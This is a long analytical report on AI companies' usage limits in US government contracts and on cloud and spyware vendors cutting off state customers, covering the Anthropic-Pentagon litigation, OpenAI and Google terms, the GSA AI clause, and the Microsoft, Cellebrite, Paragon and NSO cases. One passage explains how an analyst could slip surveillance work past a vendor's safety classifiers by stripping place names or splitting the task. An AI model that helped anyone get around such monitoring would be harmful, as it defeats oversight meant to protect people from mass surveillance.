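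The danger of hidden faults is little reason to exclude Anthropic in particular. Any language model can behave in ways its makers did not intend, so an agency cannot avoid this danger by buying only from companies that accept every lawful use. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If being able to shape a model's behaviour makes a supplier a risk, every AI company is one. OpenAI would be a greater risk than Anthropic by that standard, because its Pentagon contract lets it keep filters that can block a request while the military is using its model.

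The Pentagon needs a way to distinguish Anthropic from its rivals, and the natural one is motive. A company that has declared moral objections to certain uses has more reason than others to train those objections into its product. Yet the majority held that motive does not matter under § 4713. The majority could reply that the secretary need not prove a bad motive but may still treat a company's views as evidence of what it might do. That position is coherent, but it allows an agency to treat a supplier's openly stated limits as evidence that the supplier might cheat.

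### What each ruling leaves a seller free to do

Under Judge Lin's ruling, a seller does not become a supply chain risk under § 3252 by writing limits into its terms, refusing to drop them, defending them in public or asking how the military is using its product. But the ruling gives the seller no right to keep the contract and no help in enforcing the limits. The Pentagon can decline the terms and buy from someone else.

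A seller may also refuse the Pentagon's terms under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, since the court did not order Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. But the Pentagon may then exclude the product from its own systems and from the work that contractors do on them, without showing that the seller meant any harm. The heads of civilian agencies have the same power under § 4713. The ruling does not revive Hegseth's wider order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government conceded in California that this order had no statutory basis.

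Being excluded can hurt a company that sells through others far more than losing a contract. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the measures, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had already switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence.

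Other companies now have to take that into account when they decide whether to set limits. The trade association CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Lawyers at Blank Rome, writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Contractors may well go further than the court did, since dropping a supplier is simpler than proving that its software never interacts with a Pentagon system.

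Thayer, whose think tank filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Judge Lin would let the Pentagon solve that problem by replacing the supplier. The D.C. Circuit majority would also let the Pentagon keep the supplier out of other companies' work for the military.

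On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Judge Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the secretary had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three successes do not show how many similar petitions failed, and full-court rehearings are rare.

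In California, the government had appealed Judge Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear Anthropic's case, it would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment. Until then, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under § 4713 stands.

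## Contracts that let the government use AI for any lawful purpose

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because it refused a contract clause that OpenAI and Google accepted. The clause lets the government use a product for any lawful purpose. How much a company gives up by signing it depends on the rights the company would otherwise have as a seller to the US government.

### What a seller starts with

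On paper, sellers' rights are fairly generous, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, makes the seller's standard terms the starting point for commercial purchases. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology that an agency may ask for wider rights of use, but the seller can refuse or charge for them. Many agencies get AI as an upgrade to office software they already license, and the terms of the old licence then usually apply. Others order from a catalogue of contracts negotiated in advance by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. If GSA accepted a vendor's usage policy in one of these contracts, an ordering agency generally can't override it.

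Enforcing the usage policy is much harder. The standard disputes clause, FAR 52.233-1, requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" with the work until the dispute is resolved, and FAR 52.212-4(d) imposes the same duty in contracts for commercial products. Under GSA's version of those commercial terms, GSAR 552.212-4(w), a supplier that believes an agency has broken its licence must bring a claim and keep performing in the meantime. It may not suspend the government's rights on its own initiative unless the contract allows it. Most usage policies let the seller suspend a customer's account, but that provision has little force against an agency that buys through GSA.

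The basic text of FAR 52.233-1 covers disputes "arising under" the contract, while an alternative text adds disputes "relating to" it. A seller whose contract has only the basic text might stop work and argue that the government's breach of a usage limit falls outside the duty to keep working during a dispute. This would be a large risk, because an agency that disagreed could terminate the contract for default and charge the seller for a replacement.

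In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each as "other transactions", a flexible form of contract used mainly for research and prototypes. Tillipman notes that neither the FAR nor the Contract Disputes Act, the statute behind the standard disputes clause, governs these agreements. They don't automatically require a company to keep working during a dispute or give it a route to compensation. Both depend on what the company negotiated. OpenAI has not disclosed what kind of contract its 2026 agreement is, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company may suspend service during a dispute with the Pentagon.

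### The January 2026 memo

In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this second instruction as covering both a company's contract terms and the filters and refusals built into its product. On that reading, the Pentagon should avoid any model that declines a lawful military request because of its maker's safety policy.

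An "any lawful use" clause removes the seller's ground for objecting to uses that are already legal, but does not make any other use legal. Whether a use is allowed then depends only on whether it is lawful, and government lawyers judge that first. A court may review their judgement if someone with a right to sue brings a case, but people affected by a classified programme rarely know about it, and the seller generally cannot sue on their behalf.

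### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their agreement hours after Hegseth moved against Anthropic. They had negotiated for only a few days, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the deal "rushed". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic, and some users organised a boycott. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording for the agreement.

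OpenAI describes three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The contract clauses it has published are narrower.

| Published term | What it adds to existing law |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes" | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Little, unless the Pentagon later loosens its policy |
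| No high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities | Little, for the same reason |
| Intelligence work must follow the Fourth Amendment and surveillance law; no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities" | Little or nothing |
| No domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the use of troops as police) and other law permit | Nothing |
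| No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data (March) | Probably a real limit |
| No use by Pentagon intelligence agencies without a new agreement (March) | A real limit, though OpenAI reports it as something the Pentagon "affirmed" and quotes no contract text |

Restating the law in a contract still has some value. Tillipman points out that OpenAI could not sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat the same conduct as a breach of its contract.

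The weapons clause shows how much a contract term can differ from a red line. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review some systems. If a weapon that operates with very little human involvement passed that review, the contract would not clearly stop OpenAI's model from directing it.

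OpenAI says the agreement refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon could not widen its permissions by rewriting them. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the weapons directive (25 January 2023) but none for the surveillance statutes and orders. OpenAI would therefore have a fair argument that the old rules still apply if the Pentagon loosened the directive, but a weaker one if Congress loosened surveillance law, unless an unpublished clause fixes the date for all the rules.

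The March wording on surveillance goes furthest beyond existing law. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's historical location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read that ruling as covering data it bought. A promise to follow the law would therefore not stop such purchases, but the March wording bans using "commercially acquired" personal information to deliberately track Americans.

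Two qualifiers weaken the ban. The first, "consistent with applicable laws", might simply reinforce the prohibition, or it might mean that surveillance is forbidden only where the law already forbids it. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement favours the second reading, because it leaves interpretation to the Pentagon. The ban also applies only to "intentional" surveillance. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign agent's contacts and the results include profiles of forty Americans, the Pentagon could call those profiles incidental because the analyst's target was the foreign agent. Tillipman warns that this second qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products.

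OpenAI has a reasonable reply to the first objection. The sentence about purchased data records what "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit". If the Pentagon later argued that lawful purchases fall outside the ban, OpenAI could point out that the Pentagon had signed a statement saying the opposite. OpenAI has no such reply about incidental results, because that sentence also covers only "deliberate" tracking.

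### Can OpenAI verify its own limits?

OpenAI relies more on its cloud delivery and safety stack than on this wording. It does not install the model on "edge" devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone), and its employees with security clearances work alongside the Pentagon's users.

How far this lets OpenAI "independently verify" its red lines depends on what it would need to know to check each one. OpenAI knows where its model runs. It can probably tell which organisations hold accounts, and so whether an intelligence agency is using the service directly, but not whether another office is passing results to that agency.

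The surveillance limit is harder to check. OpenAI would have to know whose data the user has, how the user got it and what the user wants it for. A classifier could well flag an obvious case, such as an analyst who uploads a year of coordinates from Ohio and asks where each phone spends the night. But the analyst might strip out the place names, or ask only for a program that groups coordinates by time of day and run it on a government computer. OpenAI would then see an ordinary coding task.

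OpenAI argues that cloud delivery rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. This is persuasive for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but less so for choosing targets. A model in a data centre can rank a list of targets and send it to another system, and OpenAI can't tell from the list whether a person reviewed it before anyone fired. The Washington Post reported that Claude was already generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's software.

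The cleared employees could fill some of these gaps by asking users what they are doing. OpenAI has not said how many cleared employees there are, what they may look at or whether they can halt a task. Altman told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Secrecy rules would also keep the cleared employees from describing classified misuse to colleagues without clearance, possibly including the executives who would have to decide how to respond.

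OpenAI can therefore confirm some facts about how the Pentagon uses its model and catch careless or blatant misuse, but it cannot reliably check whether the Pentagon follows the two limits that have caused most of the controversy.

OpenAI has far more power to stop a use than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. If OpenAI terminated the agreement, the model would stop working for the Pentagon. Tillipman writes in Washington Technology that, ironically, OpenAI's control of its infrastructure may constrain the government more than the express limits Anthropic wanted. She also suggests that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's structure because it removes the risk of a supplier disabling the model in mid-operation. That is true of the legal wording, but as a technical matter, a service that OpenAI hosts is easier to interrupt than a model the Pentagon holds on its own network.

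It is uncertain whether OpenAI would use that power against a customer this large. Altman said he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would encourage the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If the Pentagon finds a filter too strict, it can switch to another supplier without settling who was right about the contract.

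### Google and xAI

Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work in April 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), the agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, whereas Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. The Information first reported Google's term, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. OpenAI's published terms leave open what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. Google's term largely settles this, because the Pentagon can have the filter changed.

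Google says it has the same two main red lines. A spokesperson said it still supported a consensus against using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". This is a statement about what ought to happen, and it is unclear whether the condition about human oversight applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

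The case for Google's approach is that it promises only what a supplier can deliver. By keeping no veto, the company avoids claiming that it can judge military operations from afar, and its customer knows in advance what it is buying. Google also said that providing access through its commercial interface, on industry-standard terms, was a responsible way to support national security. But more than 600 of its employees urged Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse classified work altogether, because harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

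Google gives up control only over "lawful" decisions under the veto term, which leaves it limited room to contest unlawful ones. But Google would have to show that a decision was unlawful, probably without seeing the orders or legal advice behind it.

Much less is known about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, xAI agreed to supply models for classified use. The Washington Examiner lists it alongside OpenAI and Google but does not report any limits on use or who controls the filters. Altman's prediction that xAI would accept anything is a rival's guess and weak evidence of the contract's terms.

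### The civilian clause

GSA tried to extend the same approach to civilian agencies. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for their AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies" and overrode any conflicting usage policy.

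The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), noted that the draft's refusal ban would affect the filters and guardrails that operate while a model is answering. The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, so refusals that came from training could stay. A vendor and an agency could also agree to change the licence and the refusal ban for a particular order, though few agencies were likely to give up rights they had under the standard terms.

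A less noticed part of the draft would have made it harder for vendors to discover misuse. It required "eyes off" handling of government data, so vendor staff could read prompts and answers only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. Checking whether an agency had broken the usage policy was not a permitted reason. Staff had to log each time they read the data, and the government could see the log. Governments have good reason to want such rules, because they protect sensitive records.

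The government, by contrast, could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, without disclosing its methods. If there was a performance problem, it could suspend use until the vendor fixed the problem.

In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), Tillipman argued that the draft's refusal ban failed to distinguish between two kinds of refusal. Vendors refuse some topics to avoid bad publicity, and an agency would lose nothing if they stopped. They refuse others because they know the model is likely to give a confident wrong answer, for instance about medicine. Removing those refusals would make the output worse, even though the draft also required truthful output. The draft did not settle who would bear the loss if an agency relied on a wrong answer.

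She thought the best defence of the draft was that most agencies lack the engineers and lawyers to negotiate AI terms or police vendors' behaviour, so a strict standard clause may be the only protection they get. She would rather build up the agencies' expertise, but that would take years, and agencies are buying AI now.

GSA's revised draft in June dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals, and limited the government's licence to the scope of the contract, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but still found parts of the draft unworkable. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

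The agency issued its final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking, and the text became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government can now suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. The government may still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. Vendors must report any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails within seven days.

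The final clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But it lacks the "any lawful" licence, so it contains much less that a usage limit could conflict with. A vendor selling to a civilian agency may therefore be able to keep a ban on mass surveillance that the Pentagon would insist on removing.

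Enforcing it would be difficult, partly because of the clause's data rules. The June draft let vendors use government data only to perform the contract, provide support or do what the contracting officer approved in writing. Tillipman complained in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (2026) that GSA had not said when records of system activity counted as government data. She wrote that such records can reveal an agency's work, for example through patterns of refusals or a spike in activity at one office.

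GSA then adopted a definition close to the one she proposed. It covers records that result from the government's use of the model and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. A vendor would want these records if it suspected misuse, but it may now need the government's permission to use them to investigate.

Reactions to the final text focused mostly on ideology. The March draft had required models to avoid "ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. GSA replaced this with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Tillipman's response to the change supplied the headline of Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worried that officials might call content they disliked "ideological" and refuse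 to work with its maker. The agency's power to suspend at any time, without proving a breach, makes that easier. A vendor that objects to the agency's conduct has to keep working and file a claim.

### One search of purchased location data

Suppose a Pentagon office that is not an intelligence agency buys phone location records from a data broker for people living near several bases in the United States. The office wants to know which of their phones were at a protest outside one base, and it says the purpose is to protect its personnel.

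If the office uses OpenAI's model, the March wording probably forbids the search. The office is picking out individuals from purchased data, so it can't easily call the tracking incidental. The ban may not cover everyone in the file, because it protects "U.S. persons and nationals", which normally includes citizens and permanent residents but not a foreign student on a visa. OpenAI might notice the search if the records themselves pass through its classifiers or if one of its cleared employees hears about the project. The office's lawyers would decide first whether the search was allowed. OpenAI could overrule them in practice by blocking the request, but the Pentagon might answer that the search was lawful and the contract permits all lawful purposes. A block would not recover a list of phones the model had already produced, and the office would still have the broker's data.

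Google might see the same request if it hosts its model for the office, but the office has more ways to respond. It can say that an analyst checks every match, which arguably meets the "appropriate human oversight" condition in Google's stated red line. If a filter blocks the search, the office can ask Google to adjust it, which Google has reportedly agreed to do. Google could complain or decline to renew the agreement. It could refuse outright only by claiming that the search was illegal, and the government has been more confident about the legality of buying such data than about any other point.

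xAI has no public term that forbids the search, and it is not known whether the company could see the request. If its agreement contains only the standard language from Hegseth's memo, only the office's lawyers would decide whether the search could go ahead.

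## Cloud and spyware companies that cut off state customers

Anthropic could not see into the Pentagon's closed networks and never accused the Pentagon of breaking a usage limit. But some sellers of cloud storage and phone-hacking tools have cut off state customers after deciding that those customers had probably misused their products. In the three best-known cases, all from 2025, the seller acted after outsiders had found and published evidence of misuse.

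### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sells the Israeli defence ministry software, cloud storage and AI services on ordinary commercial terms. After complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) stated on 15 May that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its AI or Azure, its cloud platform, to target or harm people in Gaza. The company and an outside firm it hired had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers use its software on their own machines, or what happens in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies provide.

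On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a segregated part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit's own servers had previously held the calls of tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

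By July the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. The documents did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

Microsoft said it never knew the unit was storing civilians' calls. One intelligence source thought Microsoft's Israeli managers must have guessed, since the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Both accounts could be true if the managers kept their suspicions from headquarters. The Institute for Human Rights and Business takes that view of the first review in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, writing that "those who knew most told the least". The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation. The Jerusalem Post reported a claim that local management had not been fully open about how the ministry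 used Microsoft's systems.

On 15 August 2025 Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. It also settled on a more specific reading of its standard terms, saying that they prohibited storing calls obtained through "broad or mass surveillance of civilians". In May it had said its terms forbade uses that harm people or affect them in ways the law prohibits. Microsoft had written these terms itself and did not need the customer's agreement to interpret them, whereas the Pentagon and its AI suppliers had argued for months over similar words.

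### What Microsoft examined

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI. The reviewers had read Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that they had not opened the ministry's files because Microsoft promises customers that it will not look at their content in this kind of investigation.

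Business records can show how much storage a customer pays for, in which country, and which AI services it has switched on, but not what the files contain, since storage costs the same for intercepted calls as for payroll records. Emails between engineers and the unit might show more about the purpose, but Microsoft has not published any. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, some of which came from people outside Microsoft who had information the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

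Microsoft therefore said publicly only that it had evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It was apparently blunter in private. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that, according to the Guardian's sources, Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms of service.

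Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026 without changing its findings. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services in line with the terms. This put the burden of proof on the customer, which is understandable when the customer knows what is in the files and the seller refuses to look at them. But an intelligence agency can hardly open its archive to a foreign company to clear itself.

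Microsoft also promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts, an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, and a review of how it oversees staff who hold foreign security clearances. The review may matter most, because an employee with an Israeli clearance could learn what a project is for and be legally barred from telling managers in the United States. None of the new measures lets Microsoft inspect what a customer stores. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* reports that nobody in the inquiry examined the data itself.

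In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Yotam Berger (2025), a Stanford legal researcher and former West Bank correspondent, asks where a company should stop once it starts judging such programmes. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself and not just to hosting it, Berger wonders whether it should also worry about the unit's use of Word, Excel or Windows. Microsoft could answer that the unit turned to Azure for capacity it lacked, while a spreadsheet adds little to a surveillance programme. It has not publicly set out such a test, so other government customers have to guess which of their services might be at risk.

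### What became of the recordings

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. When Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks later, Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data and lost no operational capability.

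Those officials had an interest in playing down the damage, and a later criminal case suggests that Israel did lose access to some recordings. US prosecutors are relying on six recorded calls in a case against a man accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access to the cloud services that held them. The FBI still has its copies. The defendant has asked for prosecutors to be stopped from authenticating them, and no ruling had been reported as of mid-October 2026.

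If the filing is accurate, the suspension blocked access to potential evidence in a murderous attack, while most of the archive that prompted the suspension had probably already been moved elsewhere. A seller that disables storage without examining the files cannot separate those it objects to from the rest.

### Cellebrite and Serbia

Amnesty International had much more direct evidence of misuse in Serbia, because it could examine the phones. In February 2024 Serbian police took Slaviša Milanov, a local journalist, to a police station after a traffic stop and had him leave his phone at reception. When he got it back, its data and Wi-Fi were turned off, and he asked Amnesty's Security Lab to examine it.

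The lab found that someone had unlocked the phone with a product from the Israeli company Cellebrite, whose tools let police copy the contents of a locked device. It also found previously undocumented spyware, which it named NoviSpy. The spyware could collect personal data and turn on the microphone or camera. The police had not asked Milanov for his passcode or told him they wanted to search the phone.

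Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) reports on similar checks of phones belonging to two dozen activists and journalists. In at least two cases, the authorities had used Cellebrite's UFED tool to get past a phone's security and then installed NoviSpy. The spyware communicated with servers in Serbia, and one sample connected directly to internet addresses associated with the BIA, the country's security agency.

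This evidence links a particular product to a particular phone while the police were holding it. Cellebrite's licence requires a warrant unless the owner consents, but the evidence alone does not prove that the police lacked one. Amnesty relied on the owners' accounts for that. The Serbian government did not comment on the findings, so it produced no warrants in response.

Cellebrite (2024) announced on 16 December that it was investigating and might end its relationship with any agency involved. On 25 February 2025 it said it had found it appropriate to stop "the relevant customers" from using its products "at this time". heise online's *After Amnesty's accusations* noted that Cellebrite did not name the customers or explain what it had found.

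Serbian authorities kept using Cellebrite's UFED tool while the company investigated. On 25 December police detained a student activist who had tried to attend a ruling party rally, and Amnesty later found that UFED had unlocked his phone, according to SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025). Amnesty also found at least two more cases but did not describe them in detail.

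The words "at this time" leave Cellebrite free to restore service. In Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025), the head of the Security Lab called on Cellebrite to overhaul its customer checks before it does. He also wanted all exports of such tools to Serbia to stop until the country had independent oversight of surveillance. Cellebrite has not said publicly what a suspended agency would have to do to get the tool back.

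Norway's foreign ministry and a United Nations agency could also have limited the misuse. The ministry had paid for the UFED equipment as aid to Serbia, and the agency had handled the purchase. The ministry said that targeting civil society, if confirmed, would clearly violate the purpose it had agreed with Serbia. Amnesty blamed both for handing over the tool without adequate checks or safeguards.

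Google had more practical power. Amnesty and Google's researchers used traces on a protest organiser's phone to identify a previously unknown flaw in Android that UFED exploited. The resulting fix protected millions of devices by blocking that method on every updated phone, whether or not police had a warrant.

### Paragon and Italy

In the Italian case, the seller and the customer disagreed about who should be allowed to look for the evidence. In late January 2025 WhatsApp said it had warned about 90 people that someone had targeted them with Graphite, spyware made by Paragon, an Israeli company that sells only to governments. One of them was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, which had run an undercover investigation of the youth wing of the prime minister's party. Within a week the Guardian reported that Paragon had ended its contracts with Italy because it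 believed the country had broken terms that barred targeting journalists and activists.

Italy gave a different account. In February the government told parliament that the contracts were still in force, and the intelligence services then suspended their use of Graphite. In June COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the services, reported that Paragon and the services had suspended the contracts and later ended them by agreement.

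Paragon said days later that it had offered the government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against the journalist, and that it had ended the contracts because Italy declined. The government's intelligence coordination office confirmed that it had refused. It said Italy could not verify how such a check would work or what it would cover, and that letting a foreign company examine its intelligence services' activity would damage their standing with partner agencies.

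Both positions are reasonable. Paragon evidently needed Italy's cooperation because it could not answer the question from its own records. Italy had cause to worry that a search for one journalist's number might expose other targets. But if a customer may refuse every inspection, it can make a ban on targeting journalists unenforceable. Ending the contract over such a refusal is one of the few responses open to a seller in Paragon's position.

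The committee instead examined the intelligence services' Graphite logs. It concluded that the services had lawfully monitored two activists from a migrant rescue group, but it found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. Members of parliament are more independent than the agencies, though they still belong to the customer's state, and their search could not reveal whether another government had used Graphite against Cancellato.

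A week after the committee's report, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published forensic evidence that Graphite had infected the iPhone of Ciro Pellegrino, another Fanpage journalist. Citizen Lab could not identify which Paragon customer was responsible. The finding made it less likely that the first warning was a coincidence, but did not show whether Italy had broken its contract.

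### NSO Group's right to investigate

Paragon had to negotiate for access to the evidence, whereas NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, says its contracts already oblige customers to cooperate when it investigates suspected misuse, including by handing over system logs. NSO reserves the right to suspend or terminate a customer that refuses or is found to have broken the rules. On paper, this is one of the strongest rights to judge misuse that any seller of surveillance technology has described.

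NSO still depends on the customer it is investigating for much of the evidence. It says that it does not operate Pegasus for its customers and cannot see the information they collect. A complaint usually has to come from outside, and the customer then supplies the logs that may show misuse. NSO can treat a refusal as a breach, but if a customer denies the allegation and produces logs with no sign of it, outsiders cannot check them.

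The company's transparency reports give some idea of how often it has acted against customers. In 2021 it said that it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, losing more than $100 million in revenue. It reported six more suspensions or terminations for 2022 and 2023. For 2024 it reported three investigations, one of which led it to end a contract. The report it published in January 2026 gave no such totals.

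These figures suggest that NSO has sometimes given up revenue to enforce its terms. They are little help in judging how much misuse it missed or tolerated, because NSO does not name the customers or the victims. When Amnesty International found traces of Pegasus in Serbia, NSO would not confirm whether Serbia was a customer. It told Amnesty that it would "thoroughly review all credible allegations of misuse", but an activist whose phone was infected cannot tell from that answer whether anyone is investigating.

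WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over the hacking of about 1,400 devices. NSO argued that its government customers were responsible for using the spyware, but court filings that became public in 2024 described a much smaller role for them. The customer entered a phone number, and NSO's system delivered Pegasus to the device. In December 2024, a federal judge in California found NSO liable for breaking computer crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. The judge later cut this to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

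The case concerned NSO's intrusion into WhatsApp's systems, so the court did not decide whether any customer had chosen an improper target. But the description of the delivery process weakens the claim that NSO can only investigate afterwards. A company whose system carries out the infection could probably check targets beforehand, for example by blocking certain country codes. NSO has said that Pegasus cannot target American numbers. A filter for journalists would be much harder, because a phone number does not reveal its owner's profession.

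### Delay, appeal and the next supplier

The three cut-offs of 2025 differed in speed and in what the customer had left afterwards.

| Seller and customer | Who found the evidence | Time from publication to cut-off | What the customer could turn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Journalists, from insiders and leaked documents | 50 days | Its own backups and, reportedly, Amazon's cloud |
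| Cellebrite and Serbia | Amnesty's forensic laboratory | 71 days | Rival extraction tools and Serbia's own spyware |
| Paragon and Italy | WhatsApp, which warned the targets | About a week, on the Guardian's account; Italy describes a later, agreed end | Other spyware companies |

The delays are far longer when measured from the start of the misuse. Cellebrite made its decision a year after the police unlocked Milanov's phone, and Unit 8200 had reportedly been storing calls on Azure since 2022. The investigations were fairly quick once they began, and most of the delay passed before anyone outside noticed the misuse.

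Neither Microsoft nor Cellebrite is known to have suspended service when it opened its investigation. The Serbian authorities unlocked another activist's phone while Cellebrite was investigating, which an immediate suspension might have prevented. Microsoft would probably have been too late even if it had suspended service immediately, because Unit 8200 appears to have moved its recordings in early August, before the company announced its second review. But a seller that suspends service at once punishes the customer before establishing any misuse, and a police force that lost its extraction tool over a false accusation might be unable to open a phone in a kidnapping case. For storage, a seller could reduce that harm by temporarily blocking the customer from deleting or exporting files but still letting it read them. Such a block would be harder to justify if the files were needed in an ongoing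 military operation.

The customers had more opportunity to object than the people under surveillance. Microsoft discussed its decision with the Israeli ministry and invited the ministry to show that it had complied. Italy could refuse Paragon's check and publish its own version of events. None of the three governments is known to have challenged the cut-off in court. When Amnesty published its report, Milanov still did not know what the police had copied from his phone. The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded had no part in Microsoft's review. Neither they nor Milanov can appeal if a seller restores service.

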